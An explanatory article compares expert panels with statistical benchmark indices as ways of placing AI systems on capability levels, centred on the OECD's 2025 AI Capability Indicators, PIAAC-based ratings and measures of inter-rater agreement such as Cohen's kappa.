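# Expert panels and statistical benchmark indices as ways of assigning AI capability levels

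## What does it mean to say that an AI system is at a certain level?

An AI capability level is a named step on an ordered scale, with a description of what a system at that step can do. There are two main ways to place a system on such a scale. A panel of experts can compare the evidence about the system with the written descriptions, as experts did for the scales that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025. Or a statistician can fit a model to the system's results on many tests and calculate a score, which is how the research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone still has to decide what range of scores each level covers.

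### Score, scale, level

Most public claims about what an AI system can do start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The score is exact, but a minister can do almost nothing with it. It doesn't even show which ability is being tested, because one MMLU-Pro question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once, as Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*.

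A position on a continuous scale combines a system's results on many tests. If the scale works, it can compare a system that took hard tests with one that took easy tests, and the distance between them reflects how much their capabilities differ.

A level is less precise than a benchmark score, but it describes what a system can do. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defends the use of levels by arguing that benchmark results in isolation are unclear to people outside the field, and that even AI researchers don't know how those results relate to work in real situations. Officials who must monitor AI under the European Union's AI Act, or plan for AI's effects on jobs, need something they can compare with the demands of an occupation. They can make that comparison with "Level 3 in language" and a paragraph on what such a system does, but not with a score of 0.893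 alone.

Sorting AI systems into levels loses information, much as describing temperature in words does. Cool, mild, warm and hot form an ordered scale: their sequence is clear, but the step from cool to mild need not equal the step from warm to hot. Degrees Celsius form an equal-interval scale, on which a difference of five degrees is the same amount of temperature anywhere. To turn degrees into words, a forecaster has to pick cut scores, the points at which one level ends and the next begins. If "warm" starts at 20 degrees, days at 19.9 and 20.1 get different words, while days at 20.1 and 25 get the same one. Such words are useful for choosing a coat but poorly suited to plotting a trend, and the same is true of AI levels. A system that climbs from level 2 to level 3 in one year and from 3 to 4 in the next has not necessarily improved at a steady rate.

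Readers may also take a level's description to mean more than its makers intended. In 1992 the US Department of Education tested the literacy of 26,000 adults, and the test designers grouped the scores into five levels so that policymakers and the public could use them. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) reports that people publicly treated the levels as standards and took the lowest two to be "inadequate" for a well-paid job, although the designers had never tried to find out how much literacy a job requires.

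### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated with other raters, with other tasks or on another occasion. Validity is how well it measures what people take it to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as when a thermometer in direct sunlight gives steady readings that don't match the air temperature.

Under the joint standards of the American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) discusses, a test's validity depends on whether evidence and theory support a given interpretation of its scores for a given use. So a mathematics benchmark might be valid for comparing two research prototypes but useless for deciding whether a chatbot should teach children. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the related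 point that policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than about any particular mathematics benchmark.

There is little evidence that AI benchmarks are valid in this sense. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability they tested or none at all, and a little under half came with no argument or data to show validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adds a direct test on 56 benchmarks. It finds that the rankings of AI models on a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark correlate as strongly as the rankings on two benchmarks from the same category. If the categories measured different things, the correlation should be stronger within a category. The labels may be wrong, or the abilities may be distinct but rise together, since larger models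 tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns finds that size predicts performance so strongly that some statistical estimates of ability become proxies for size.

When people do the measuring, reliability becomes partly a question of inter-rater agreement: how far different raters give the same rating to the same thing, beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance matters, because raters who guess will still coincide quite often. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, write as

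$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 AI systems and decide that 50 can do a task and 50 cannot. They would agree on about 50 of the systems by chance alone.

- If they agree on 50, kappa is 0. They do no better than two people guessing.
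- If they agree on 75, kappa is 0.5. They have achieved half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.
- If they agree on all 100, kappa is 1.

Kappa can fall below 0 when raters agree less often than chance would predict. Raw agreement percentages can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. If two experts each answer "cannot" 90 times out of 100, chance alone would produce 82 agreements, and they need 91 to reach a kappa of 0.5.

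Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical paper that uses such labels, acknowledges that they are arbitrary. The basic kappa also ignores the order of the levels, so a split between levels 2 and 3 counts as much as a split between 1 and 5. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the panel is right.

### Two routes, and a survey of adults that takes both

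An expert panel reads the available evidence, from test results to demonstrations, and decides which level description fits the system. The panel can weigh evidence that no benchmark contains. A statistical index uses a model to turn benchmark scores into positions on a scale, applying the same rule to every system.

The rule also rests on assumptions. Jo and Wilson observe that a plain average treats all questions as equally informative about ability. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, drops that assumption. Under IRT, two AI models with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong.

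Tests of people have combined statistical fitting with expert judgement for decades. One example is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC, whose 2023 round tested literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. That round covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills*.

An IRT model puts adults and questions on the same 500-point scale. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that a person with a given score has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty has the same value. Someone who scores 300 in literacy therefore gets about two-thirds of the questions at 300 right. For questions at 250 the chance is 95%, and for questions at 350 it is 28%. Because the chance of success falls gradually as questions get harder, a score does not mark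 a sharp line between what the person can and cannot do.

The OECD divides the literacy scale into six levels, and the experts who designed the test summarized what adults at each level can do. The questions in this table come from the OECD's illustrations.

| Literacy level | Score range | A question at that level, with its difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Find in a bank's short text message how long a code stays valid (161) |
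| 1 | 176 to under 226 | Find the number of docking bases in a brochure on electric bicycles (215) |
| 2 | 226 to under 276 | Find out on a six-page website how to order a recycling cart (270) |
| 3 | 276 to under 326 | Decide which advertised benefits of online courses an employee's account supports (325) |
| 4 | 326 to under 376 | Find a statement on which a blogger and a study's director would agree (362) |
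| 5 | 376 and over | None in the test |

On a test made up only of questions from one level, a person in the middle of that level would answer about 67% correctly. A person at the bottom would answer about half correctly, except at the lowest level.

The 67% threshold is a convention. Earlier international surveys used 80%, and the OECD changed the figure to match PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Relationship between the level of descriptors* gives the example of a literacy question named "Summer Streets", which is placed at 350 under the 67% rule and at 369 under the 80% rule. The choice of threshold doesn't change anyone's estimated ability, but it does change the description that goes with a score, because a lower threshold matches the same score to harder questions. The National Research Council's committee, which chose 67% for the American survey of 2003, accepted that reasonable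 people could differ, and that health specialists might want 80% for tasks such as using medical materials correctly.

Setting the boundaries between levels also took judgement. PIAAC took its score ranges from older surveys. The National Research Council reports that, for the American literacy surveys of the early 1990s, analysts rated the complexity of each question, ordered the questions by difficulty and looked for breaks, which they saw roughly every 50 points.

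The 2023 test contained no questions hard enough for Level 5, the top literacy level, mainly because they would have taken too long, so the OECD extrapolated its description of that level from the hardest Level 4 tasks. The upper levels of its AI scales have a similar problem, because they rely on expert estimates where solid measurements are missing.

Even a survey of this size can produce a result that is hard to believe. Between the two rounds of PIAAC, the share of Polish adults below Level 2 in literacy rose from 18.8% to 39%, even though the population became substantially more educated. In *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?*, Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026) ask whether the measurement process, including the effects of interviewers, could partly explain the increase. The IRT model cannot remove this kind of reliability problem by itself, because it takes the recorded answers as its input.

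PIAAC is only a partial guide to AI. Its experts write the questions and describe the levels, but each adult's level depends on their answers. On the OECD's AI scales, experts also decide which level AI has reached. A question can also test a different skill when a machine answers it. One PIAAC numeracy task requires counting bottles in a package from a picture, which most adults find easy. In the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, computer scientists gave AI its lowest rating on that task because the packaging hid many of the bottles and the machines of the time could not recognise them, rather than because of the arithmetic. Jo and Wilson raise the wider concern that models of human testing treat errors as random noise, whereas an AI system's errors can shift systematically with the wording of a question.

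### Four criteria for comparing the routes

Four criteria matter in comparing expert panels with fitted indices. The first is reliability, which is whether another panel, or another set of benchmarks, would put the same system at the same level.

A level is open to checking if an outsider can follow how it was derived from the evidence. The American survey of 1992 did poorly on this. The National Research Council found that the survey's technical manual did not record who had rated the complexity of the questions or fully explain why the designers had chosen 80%. A fitted index is no easier to check if its builders withhold the scores or the code.

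Updating ratings quickly matters much more for AI than for adults, whom PIAAC tests about once a decade, because an AI rating can be useless if it is updated too slowly. The OECD finalized its first AI ratings in November 2024 and published them in June 2025. By then, as the OECD acknowledged, they left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

The remaining criterion is how a method handles disagreement. A panel can vote, average its ratings, talk until its members' views converge or publish the spread, and the choice may change the level it assigns. The benchmarks in an index can also conflict, with one model ahead on coding and another on mathematics. Which model ranks higher then depends on the index's formula, and readers who see only the final number won't know there was a conflict.

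## How does the OECD's expert panel place AI on its five-level scales?

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators on June 3, 2025, in a beta version that it expects to revise. The indicators are nine five-level scales, each for a different human ability. Five of them cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. Another covers knowledge, learning and memory, and another covers critical thinking and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing what one doesn't know. The last two cover manipulation, which means handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which means acting autonomously in physical surroundings. For each scale, the OECD's experts judged which level the best AI systems had reached by November 2024.

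### Who wrote the scales and who reviewed them

The work took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. Most of the authors were computer scientists or psychologists.

Small teams of specialists, rather than the whole panel, wrote the individual scales. The OECD names fourteen authors for social interaction, three for language, and one each for manipulation and for knowledge, learning and memory. It credits the final ratings to its expert group as a whole, but its main report doesn't state how many people took part in each rating.

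The peer review took place in late 2024. Some reviewers judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, while others assessed the scale in their own field. The OECD does not describe them as re-rating AI systems, so the review checked the scales more than the ratings. The OECD publishes the names of authors and reviewers, which at least lets outsiders judge their expertise.

### What the levels mean

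Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages by keyword. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark changes in what a system can do rather than steady gains in accuracy. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from positions people have taught it. A level 2 robot moves toy blocks from a table into a container, a level 3 robot sets the table for a meal, and a level 4 robot unloads a dishwasher. A level 5 robot helps a person get dressed.

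The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects of the capability described at that level" to be assigned a level, so one-off demonstrations do not qualify. The vision experts found a few systems with some level 4 abilities, but none performed reliably enough, so they placed vision at level 3.

The word "most" leaves more room for judgement. In its chapter on method, the OECD states the rule more strictly, writing that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level, but adds that any particular system may lack some aspects. At least one of the nine ratings depends on the difference between "most" and "all".

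### The language scale, step by step

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the language scale. They began by choosing six dimensions along which language systems differ:

- how well a system handles meaning, from single words to style
- which forms of language it can process, such as text and speech
- how many languages it covers
- how much knowledge it can access
- how well it reasons
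- how it learns

They then described what each dimension looks like at each level. The table combines some dimensions and shortens the descriptions.

| Level | Meaning | Forms and languages | Knowledge and reasoning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords | Text only, in one language | None | Follows rules written by people |
| 2 | Produces "grammatically correct language" | Two forms, in the best-resourced languages | One body of text; basic problem solving | May need a redesign and full retraining to improve |
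| 3 | "Reliably interprets and generates correct meanings" | Most forms, in a variety of languages | Several bodies of text; some logic and social reasoning | Improves through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material |
| 4 | "Appropriately interprets context in communication" | All forms, including some languages with little training data | Knowledge on the scale of the web; analysis of complex subjects | Learns continuously, without major redesigns |
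| 5 | Captures "style, tone and humour" | Any language, learned on the fly from little data | Real-time knowledge of the world; critical thinking | Learns throughout its life |

Researchers have built thousands of language tests, which they usually sort into about 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering. To gather evidence, the authors then sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. They also matched types of task to levels. Working out the grammar of a sentence is typical of level 2, scoring essays of level 3, dialogue of level 4, and describing videos of level 5.

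This matching is loose. The OECD notes that a type of task may move to another level when researchers make its tests harder. The published scale also has no cut scores, so benchmark results inform the experts' decision, but no result automatically moves a system from level 2 to level 3.

The experts then compared the best systems with the descriptions. The leading example was GPT-4o, the large language model (LLM) that OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time. It had strong knowledge of the world, worked in many languages and could improve through fine-tuning. But the experts found it could not do well-formed analytical reasoning. It also hallucinated (stated false information as though it were true) and could not learn dynamically from new experience. They placed it on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and settled on level 3 because it had most of the other features of that level. If they had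 required every feature, GPT-4o would have been at level 2, alongside Apple's Siri assistant.

The reasons given for this rating don't fit the scale perfectly. GPT-4o's inability to learn dynamically should not have counted against it at level 3, which requires only fine-tuning, because continuous learning first appears at level 4. GPT-4o also already did some of what the level 4 description covers, since its best-known use was dialogue. A system that has part of level 4 but lacks part of level 3 has no obvious place on a five-step scale, and the scale has no weights for its dimensions. Another panel could have read the same evidence and reached level 2 or a clear level 3.

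The summary table in the OECD overview adds to the problem by shortening the description of level 3. In the table, level 3 systems have "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", but in the full scale they have only "some forms" of logic and social reasoning. A minister who read only the table could conclude that AI was good at logical reasoning in 2024. The surrounding text corrects this by listing weak analytical reasoning among the failings that held LLMs back.

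### The nine ratings of November 2024

The experts put AI at level 3 on four scales and at level 2 on the other five. These ratings are two years old, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

| Ability | Level in November 2024 | Example systems | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Benchmarks for half of about 40 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Analysis of example systems |
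| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning programs | Benchmarks and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading LLMs | Three benchmarks, analysed question by question |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | No single system | 120 applications, plus ratings of 32 component abilities |
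| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Literature, workshops and interviews |

Each rating is for the best kind of AI in that field, and different kinds led in different fields, so no single system had all nine ratings. In problem solving, the level 2 rating was for symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules and logic to tasks such as planning deliveries. The OECD put LLMs at level 1 there because they hallucinated and failed unpredictably. In creativity, the level 3 example was AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, which found strategies that surprised people. LLMs were typically at level 2.

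A leading chatbot in late 2024 would therefore have rated lower than the table suggests, with a 3 in language and knowledge, a 2 in social interaction, creativity and metacognition, and a 1 in problem solving. Anyone using the ratings to decide what a chatbot could do in an office would need these lower scores, but would have to piece them together from the OECD's comments.

Two systems at the same level can also have very different abilities. GPT-4o and AIBO were both rated level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong memory for past exchanges and was much better than AIBO at solving social problems, but it had no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity.

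### Where the experts had tests and where they didn't

Ideally, each scale would be based on formal tests that both people and AI systems could take. No such tests exist for many abilities, so the OECD combines the available evidence, including benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and uses expert judgement to fill the gaps. The experts also decide how much weight to give benchmark results. The balance between testing and judgement varies greatly between scales.

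The metacognition rating came closest to being a measurement. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen took three existing benchmarks, one of which tests whether an AI model can tell if a fact is knowable. They estimated how much metacognition each question required on the five-level scale, then compared the models' performance with those estimates. They also used general benchmarks for comparison, to separate the demand for metacognition from ordinary difficulty. The OECD puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" in its full account of the scale, but gives only a 2 in the summary table.

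For vision, Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly reliably. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. They also split vision into 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, and collected ratings of each from their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT. The sample and the ratings both suggested that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, although ChatGPT's ratings are a weak check on the experts, since they may reflect the same literature the experts had read.

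Other ratings relied far more on judgement. For creativity, the experts found no comprehensive benchmark, and the few specialised ones mostly covered the lower levels, so they used examples of what AI systems had produced. Researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways, which makes it hard to decide what a test should measure. For social interaction, benchmarks were scarce, and the experts compared well-known systems on seven dimensions. The OECD warns that people tend to believe AI systems are responding socially even when they aren't, and this may affect expert raters too.

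The rating on Christian Lebiere's scale for knowledge, learning and memory came from examining how systems work and what kinds of information their design allows them to store, retrieve and learn, not from test scores. This approach can settle some questions. For example, a model whose parameters don't change after training can't learn from experience by updating them. The approach is less useful for showing how well a system does something its design permits. The OECD lists several measures that researchers could develop to fill this gap, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has learned.

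Robotics has competitions in fields such as complex manufacturing and space exploration, but few benchmarks. The robotic intelligence scale therefore draws on workshops and interviews held to build what the OECD calls a consensus view among researchers. For manipulation, Elena Messina identified 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels but found no benchmark that fully covered levels 4 or 5.

Tests for the upper levels are scarce across the scales. Relying on experts' estimates instead did little harm in 2024, if the experts were right that AI was nowhere near those levels. The shortage matters more as AI improves, because a panel without a suitable test can't easily tell when a system has reached level 4. The OECD planned to start developing the missing tests in 2027.

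### Why every rating was a 2 or a 3

AI was in the same narrow range on nine very different abilities largely because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what it had yet to achieve on the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that levels 4 and 5 generally describe things that were still hard for AI to do reliably. The best systems were therefore bound to end up near the middle.

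The level numbers alone are therefore weak evidence for the OECD's conclusion that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". If the OECD had used one level instead of two for the remaining progress, the same systems would have looked closer to the top. The level descriptions are more informative, because readers can compare what AI did at level 3 with what it would have to do at level 5 to see how far it had to go.

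Level 3 on one scale is also not equivalent to level 3 on another, as the treatment of hallucination shows. The knowledge scale has AI overcoming hallucination at level 5, and the language scale introduces critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale has AI critically evaluating its own knowledge at level 3. The people who wrote the scales evidently disagreed about how hard hallucination would be to solve. The OECD suggests that it may need to harmonise the scales on this point.

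The example also shows how much the nine abilities overlap. Full social interaction requires language, problem solving and a body, which each have their own scale, and the upper levels of problem solving require social understanding. Researchers also find it hard to isolate metacognition from other kinds of reasoning. A single weakness or technical advance in an AI system can therefore change several ratings at once, so treating the nine ratings as independent evidence about AI would count some facts more than once.

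The human standard also varies between scales, and the OECD concedes that some compare AI with average people and others with experts. In creativity, AI that mirrors the general population is at level 4, and level 5 requires work on a par with that of world-class creators. In vision, seeing as well as people ordinarily do is enough for level 5.

### Human abilities as a fixed reference point

The OECD used human abilities despite these difficulties because, it argues, they are relatively fixed over time, whereas AI progress can quickly overtake a framework that consists only of benchmarks. Once the best systems all score near the maximum on a test, it can measure little further progress. A description of what people can do should remain useful until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

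Human abilities also make it possible to compare AI with the demands of jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later working paper, uses the nine scales to estimate which occupations have demands closest to the capabilities of current AI.

The argument is convincing for the top of each scale, at least once the OECD specifies which humans it means. It is less convincing for the levels below, because the OECD ordered them by how difficult things had been for AI. Some descriptions have no human counterpart. At level 4 in language, for instance, developers can release major new versions of a system without significant changes to its architecture. If AI advances in a different order from the one the OECD expected, the levels will no longer fit, even though human abilities haven't changed.

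This had already happened to some extent by 2024. LLMs could work on problems described in everyday language, a level 3 problem-solving ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. The human reference point was stable, but AI did not gain abilities in the order of the levels leading up to it.

### Did the OECD publish the experts' votes?

The main report's chapters on the method and the ratings give one agreed level for almost every ability, but no individual ratings, votes or measures of inter-rater agreement. The OECD (2025) also published a 245-page technical report on how the experts developed the scales. The list of contents in its abstract includes responses to reviewers' feedback and a draft tenth scale for consciousness, but no votes or agreement figures.

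*OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary of the results on an EU website about digital skills, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags. However, the main report put AI at level 3 in creativity, as high as in any other ability. The summary would be more accurate if it referred only to LLMs.

The OECD accepts that many AI researchers may disagree with its ratings and invites them to get in touch. But without the individual judgements, outsiders can't calculate a kappa or find out how much the experts disagreed. The OECD reports that its experts placed LLMs on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 in language, which could mean that they all saw a borderline case or that half were sure of level 2 and half were sure of level 3.

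## How much do expert raters disagree, and are they right when tested?

The OECD hasn't published the votes behind its 2025 levels, but it has published detailed ratings from the studies that led up to them. Between 2016 and 2022, it asked several groups of computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Their views on AI are out of date, but the studies are still useful evidence of how much such experts agree. The experts agreed more about literacy than about numeracy, where they split into two camps. When the OECD compared some of their ratings with an AI model's actual answers, the experts were right about 13 questions out of 16. They would have been right about 12 if they had predicted success every time.

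### How the OECD collected the ratings

The main study began in December 2021. Eleven computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could answer each of 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions from PIAAC, the OECD's test of adult skills. They could choose 0% (a firm No), 25%, 50% (Maybe), 75%, 100% (a firm Yes) or Don't know. A rating of 25% meant that AI probably couldn't answer the question, not that it would succeed one time in four.

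Nobody had built an AI system for PIAAC, so the OECD told the experts to imagine that a research team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. The experts were to assume one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

The experts had two weeks to complete the survey. Ten days later they held a four-hour online meeting. For the meeting, each expert received a handout comparing their ratings with the group average. They discussed the questions that had divided them most, and could then change their answers.

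The OECD used a looser version of the Delphi method. In a classical Delphi study, experts answer a survey, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, until their views converge. They answer anonymously so that a forceful or senior person can't sway the others. The OECD let its experts talk to each other because no single person could know every relevant AI system.

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD developed its approach and list the main methods of collecting expert judgement. These differ in how much the experts interact and how the organisers combine their answers.

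| Method | What the experts do | How the organisers get one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Answer alone, once | Average the answers |
| Classical method | Answer alone, after practice questions that show how accurate each expert is | Average them, with more weight for the better experts |
| Delphi | Answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers, answer again | Average the revised answers |
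| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Answer practice questions and the real ones, discuss, answer the real ones again | Average them, with more weight for the better experts |
| Nominal group technique | Answer alone, discuss face to face, answer again | Average the final answers |
| Facilitated meeting | Discuss with the help of a facilitator | Help the group reach a consensus |

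Discussion spreads information, but it can also push a group towards more extreme or more uniform views. Organisers who give accurate experts more weight need a valid way to measure accuracy, and they may offend the experts. The OECD gave every expert an equal vote.

None of the 11 experts changed a rating after the meeting. Baret and colleagues report that experts often said during meetings how they would revise their judgements but didn't return to the survey, which was long. The published percentages are therefore first-round answers, without the revisions that are supposed to bring a Delphi panel closer to agreement. The OECD dropped the revision step from later studies.

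### Literacy ratings rose, as expected

To turn the ratings into a score, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, and left out the other answers. If most of the remaining votes on a question were Yes, the OECD counted it as a question AI could answer.

The OECD compared the result with a 2016 pilot study, in which 11 computer scientists answered Yes, Maybe or No during a two-day workshop. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports that the share of literacy questions AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* gives the figure for an average adult as 50%.

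This rise is believable because large pre-trained language models, introduced in 2018, had greatly improved results on language benchmarks. The ratings rose most for the hardest questions, from 20% to 70%.

A change in the panel's membership doesn't explain the rise either. Six experts took part in both studies, and the score based only on their votes rose even more, from 48% to 85%. Five of the six gave higher ratings on average than before. With so few people, though, the increase is only borderline statistically significant. The OECD reports a p-value of 0.05, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.10.

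The individual ratings behind the 80% score also varied widely. Excluding Maybe answers, the most pessimistic expert thought AI could answer 46% of the literacy questions, and the most optimistic thought it could answer all of them. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* attributes some of this gap to different ideas of what the task required. Some experts thought a system could often find the right passage by matching its wording to the question. Others, who tended to give lower ratings, thought a system would have to interpret the meaning of the text to handle the whole test and similar questions outside it.

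### Why numeracy ratings fell

In numeracy, the same method put the share of questions that AI could answer at 66%, down 14 percentage points from the study five years earlier, although AI had not become worse at arithmetic in that time. The OECD itself calls this result implausible.

The first 11 experts disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated the same questions in September 2022. Of the 15 raters, five had average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four between 80% and 100%.

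With a panel this divided, a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable. If seven experts say Yes and six say No, the question counts fully in AI's favour, but one person changing sides would make it count fully against. The effect is strongest on the hardest numeracy questions, because there were only six. Five produced a majority, so AI's score of 40% at that level represents two questions. When the OECD gave less weight to hesitant votes, only four questions produced a majority, and the score fell to 25%, or one question. A handful of votes could therefore have produced the 35-point fall that the OECD found at this level since 2016.

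Averaging all the ratings makes the fall smaller, but the average can suggest a view that nobody on the panel holds. If half the panel says 0% and half says 100%, the average is 50%, which looks like a judgement that AI is mediocre.

The results are clearer for the six experts who took part both times. The table shows the average numeracy rating each of them gave, excluding Maybe answers.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
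|---|---|---|
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |

Four of the six experts gave higher ratings in 2021, and Hobbs hardly changed. Rus went from 70% to 2%. He explained that he had imagined a more general system the second time, one that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person.

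Rus's change of interpretation has a large effect on the average. The mean for all six experts rises by only 8 points, from 58% to 67%, but without Rus it rises by 24 points. Under majority voting, he matters much less because the others can outvote him, and the six experts' score on questions of medium difficulty rises from 54% to 93%. The same six experts' answers can therefore support a claim of modest or very rapid progress, depending on how someone combines them.

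Other experts besides Rus were also unsure what "a system" meant. The OECD had asked for one system per test, but some experts pictured a separate tool for each kind of question. One question showed a salesperson's mileage log and asked how much her employer should reimburse for her last trip. Some experts rated AI highly because developers could train an existing system on many similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for that question but gave low ratings because they doubted that a single system could also answer all the rest. This problem affected the numeracy ratings more than the literacy ratings because the numeracy questions were more varied, with many more graphs, maps and pictures.

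The OECD rewrote the instructions for the four specialists. It described the skills in more detail, gave nine example questions and asked each expert to outline the system they had in mind. It also raised the budget from USD 1 million to that of a major commercial project, because the first experts had found USD 1 million unrealistic.

The specialists understood the scope of the task but still gave very different ratings, this time because they disagreed about whether to count progress expected within a year. Mathematical AI was advancing quickly in 2022, and three of them reasoned that a year of development would probably be enough to solve the test. The fourth agreed, but gave low ratings because existing techniques couldn't solve it yet.

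The OECD concluded that its experts often agreed about AI even when their ratings differed. The discussions partly support this. But a minister who sees only the ratings can't tell whether the experts largely agreed or didn't know what AI can do. The agreement also emerged in open discussion, where people may go along with their colleagues.

### How much agreement is left under stricter rules

The OECD required only a simple majority under its basic rule, but it also counted how many questions would pass stricter rules. One required two-thirds of the votes. Another also required two-thirds but gave less weight to hesitant answers, counting a 75% rating as three-quarters of a Yes. Under that rule, seven Yes votes out of ten would not be enough if all seven were 75% ratings, because they would add up to only 5.25.

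| Rule for agreement | Literacy (57 questions) | Hardest literacy questions (12) | Numeracy (56 questions) | Hardest numeracy questions (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 54 | 10 | 53 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 48 | 7 | 18 | 1 |
| Two-thirds, weighted by confidence | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, the experts still agreed on more than half of the literacy questions, but on only three of the numeracy questions. They agreed least on the hardest questions, which is a problem for using a panel to judge when AI has reached the top of a scale.

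Excluding the disputed questions changes the result, so it doesn't solve the problem of disagreement. On the hardest literacy questions, AI's score rises from 70% under the simple majority rule to 86% under the two-thirds rule, because the experts were more likely to agree on questions they thought AI could answer.

The OECD also reports the average size of the majority, which was 78% in literacy and 62% in numeracy. On individual numeracy questions, the experts agreed barely more than they would have by chance. About 13 of the 15 gave a definite answer to a typical question, and if 13 people flipped coins, the larger side would contain 61% of them on average. The experts weren't guessing, though, since many were consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

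Even the 78% agreement that the OECD found in literacy is close to what chance could produce. If nine experts each said Yes to three-quarters of the questions, chosen at random, their majorities would average 76%. Much of the agreement in literacy may therefore reflect a shared belief that AI could answer most of the questions, with less agreement about which ones. Baret and colleagues report that kappa, which corrects for chance, was generally low across the OECD's studies.

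The experts' confidence was a poor guide to their agreement. They answered "Maybe" or "Don't know" 20% of the time in literacy but only 12% of the time in numeracy, where they disagreed far more. Experts on a panel may therefore express little uncertainty even when they hold opposing views.

### Rating AI on work tasks

Tests of reading and arithmetic are fairly remote from most jobs, so the OECD also tried tasks from exams that certify workers. Twelve experts rated AI and robots on 13 tasks from six occupations in July 2022 (Kalamova, *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*). Their average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across the tasks.

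At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine of the 13 tasks, with the majority saying that AI could do four of them and could not do five. There was no such majority on the remaining four. Kalamova describes the result for the nine tasks as full consensus, but a task would count even if five experts disagreed with the other seven.

The wording of the tasks may also have affected the ratings, because the experts tended to rate tasks with short descriptions higher. In cosmetology, for instance, they had 35% confidence in AI's ability to do a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% in its ability to give a perm, which was described in detail. A short description can leave out the difficult parts of a job, and computer scientists may not know enough about cosmetology to fill them in. Some searched the internet to find out what the work involved. But a manicure may also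 be easier and safer for a robot than a perm.

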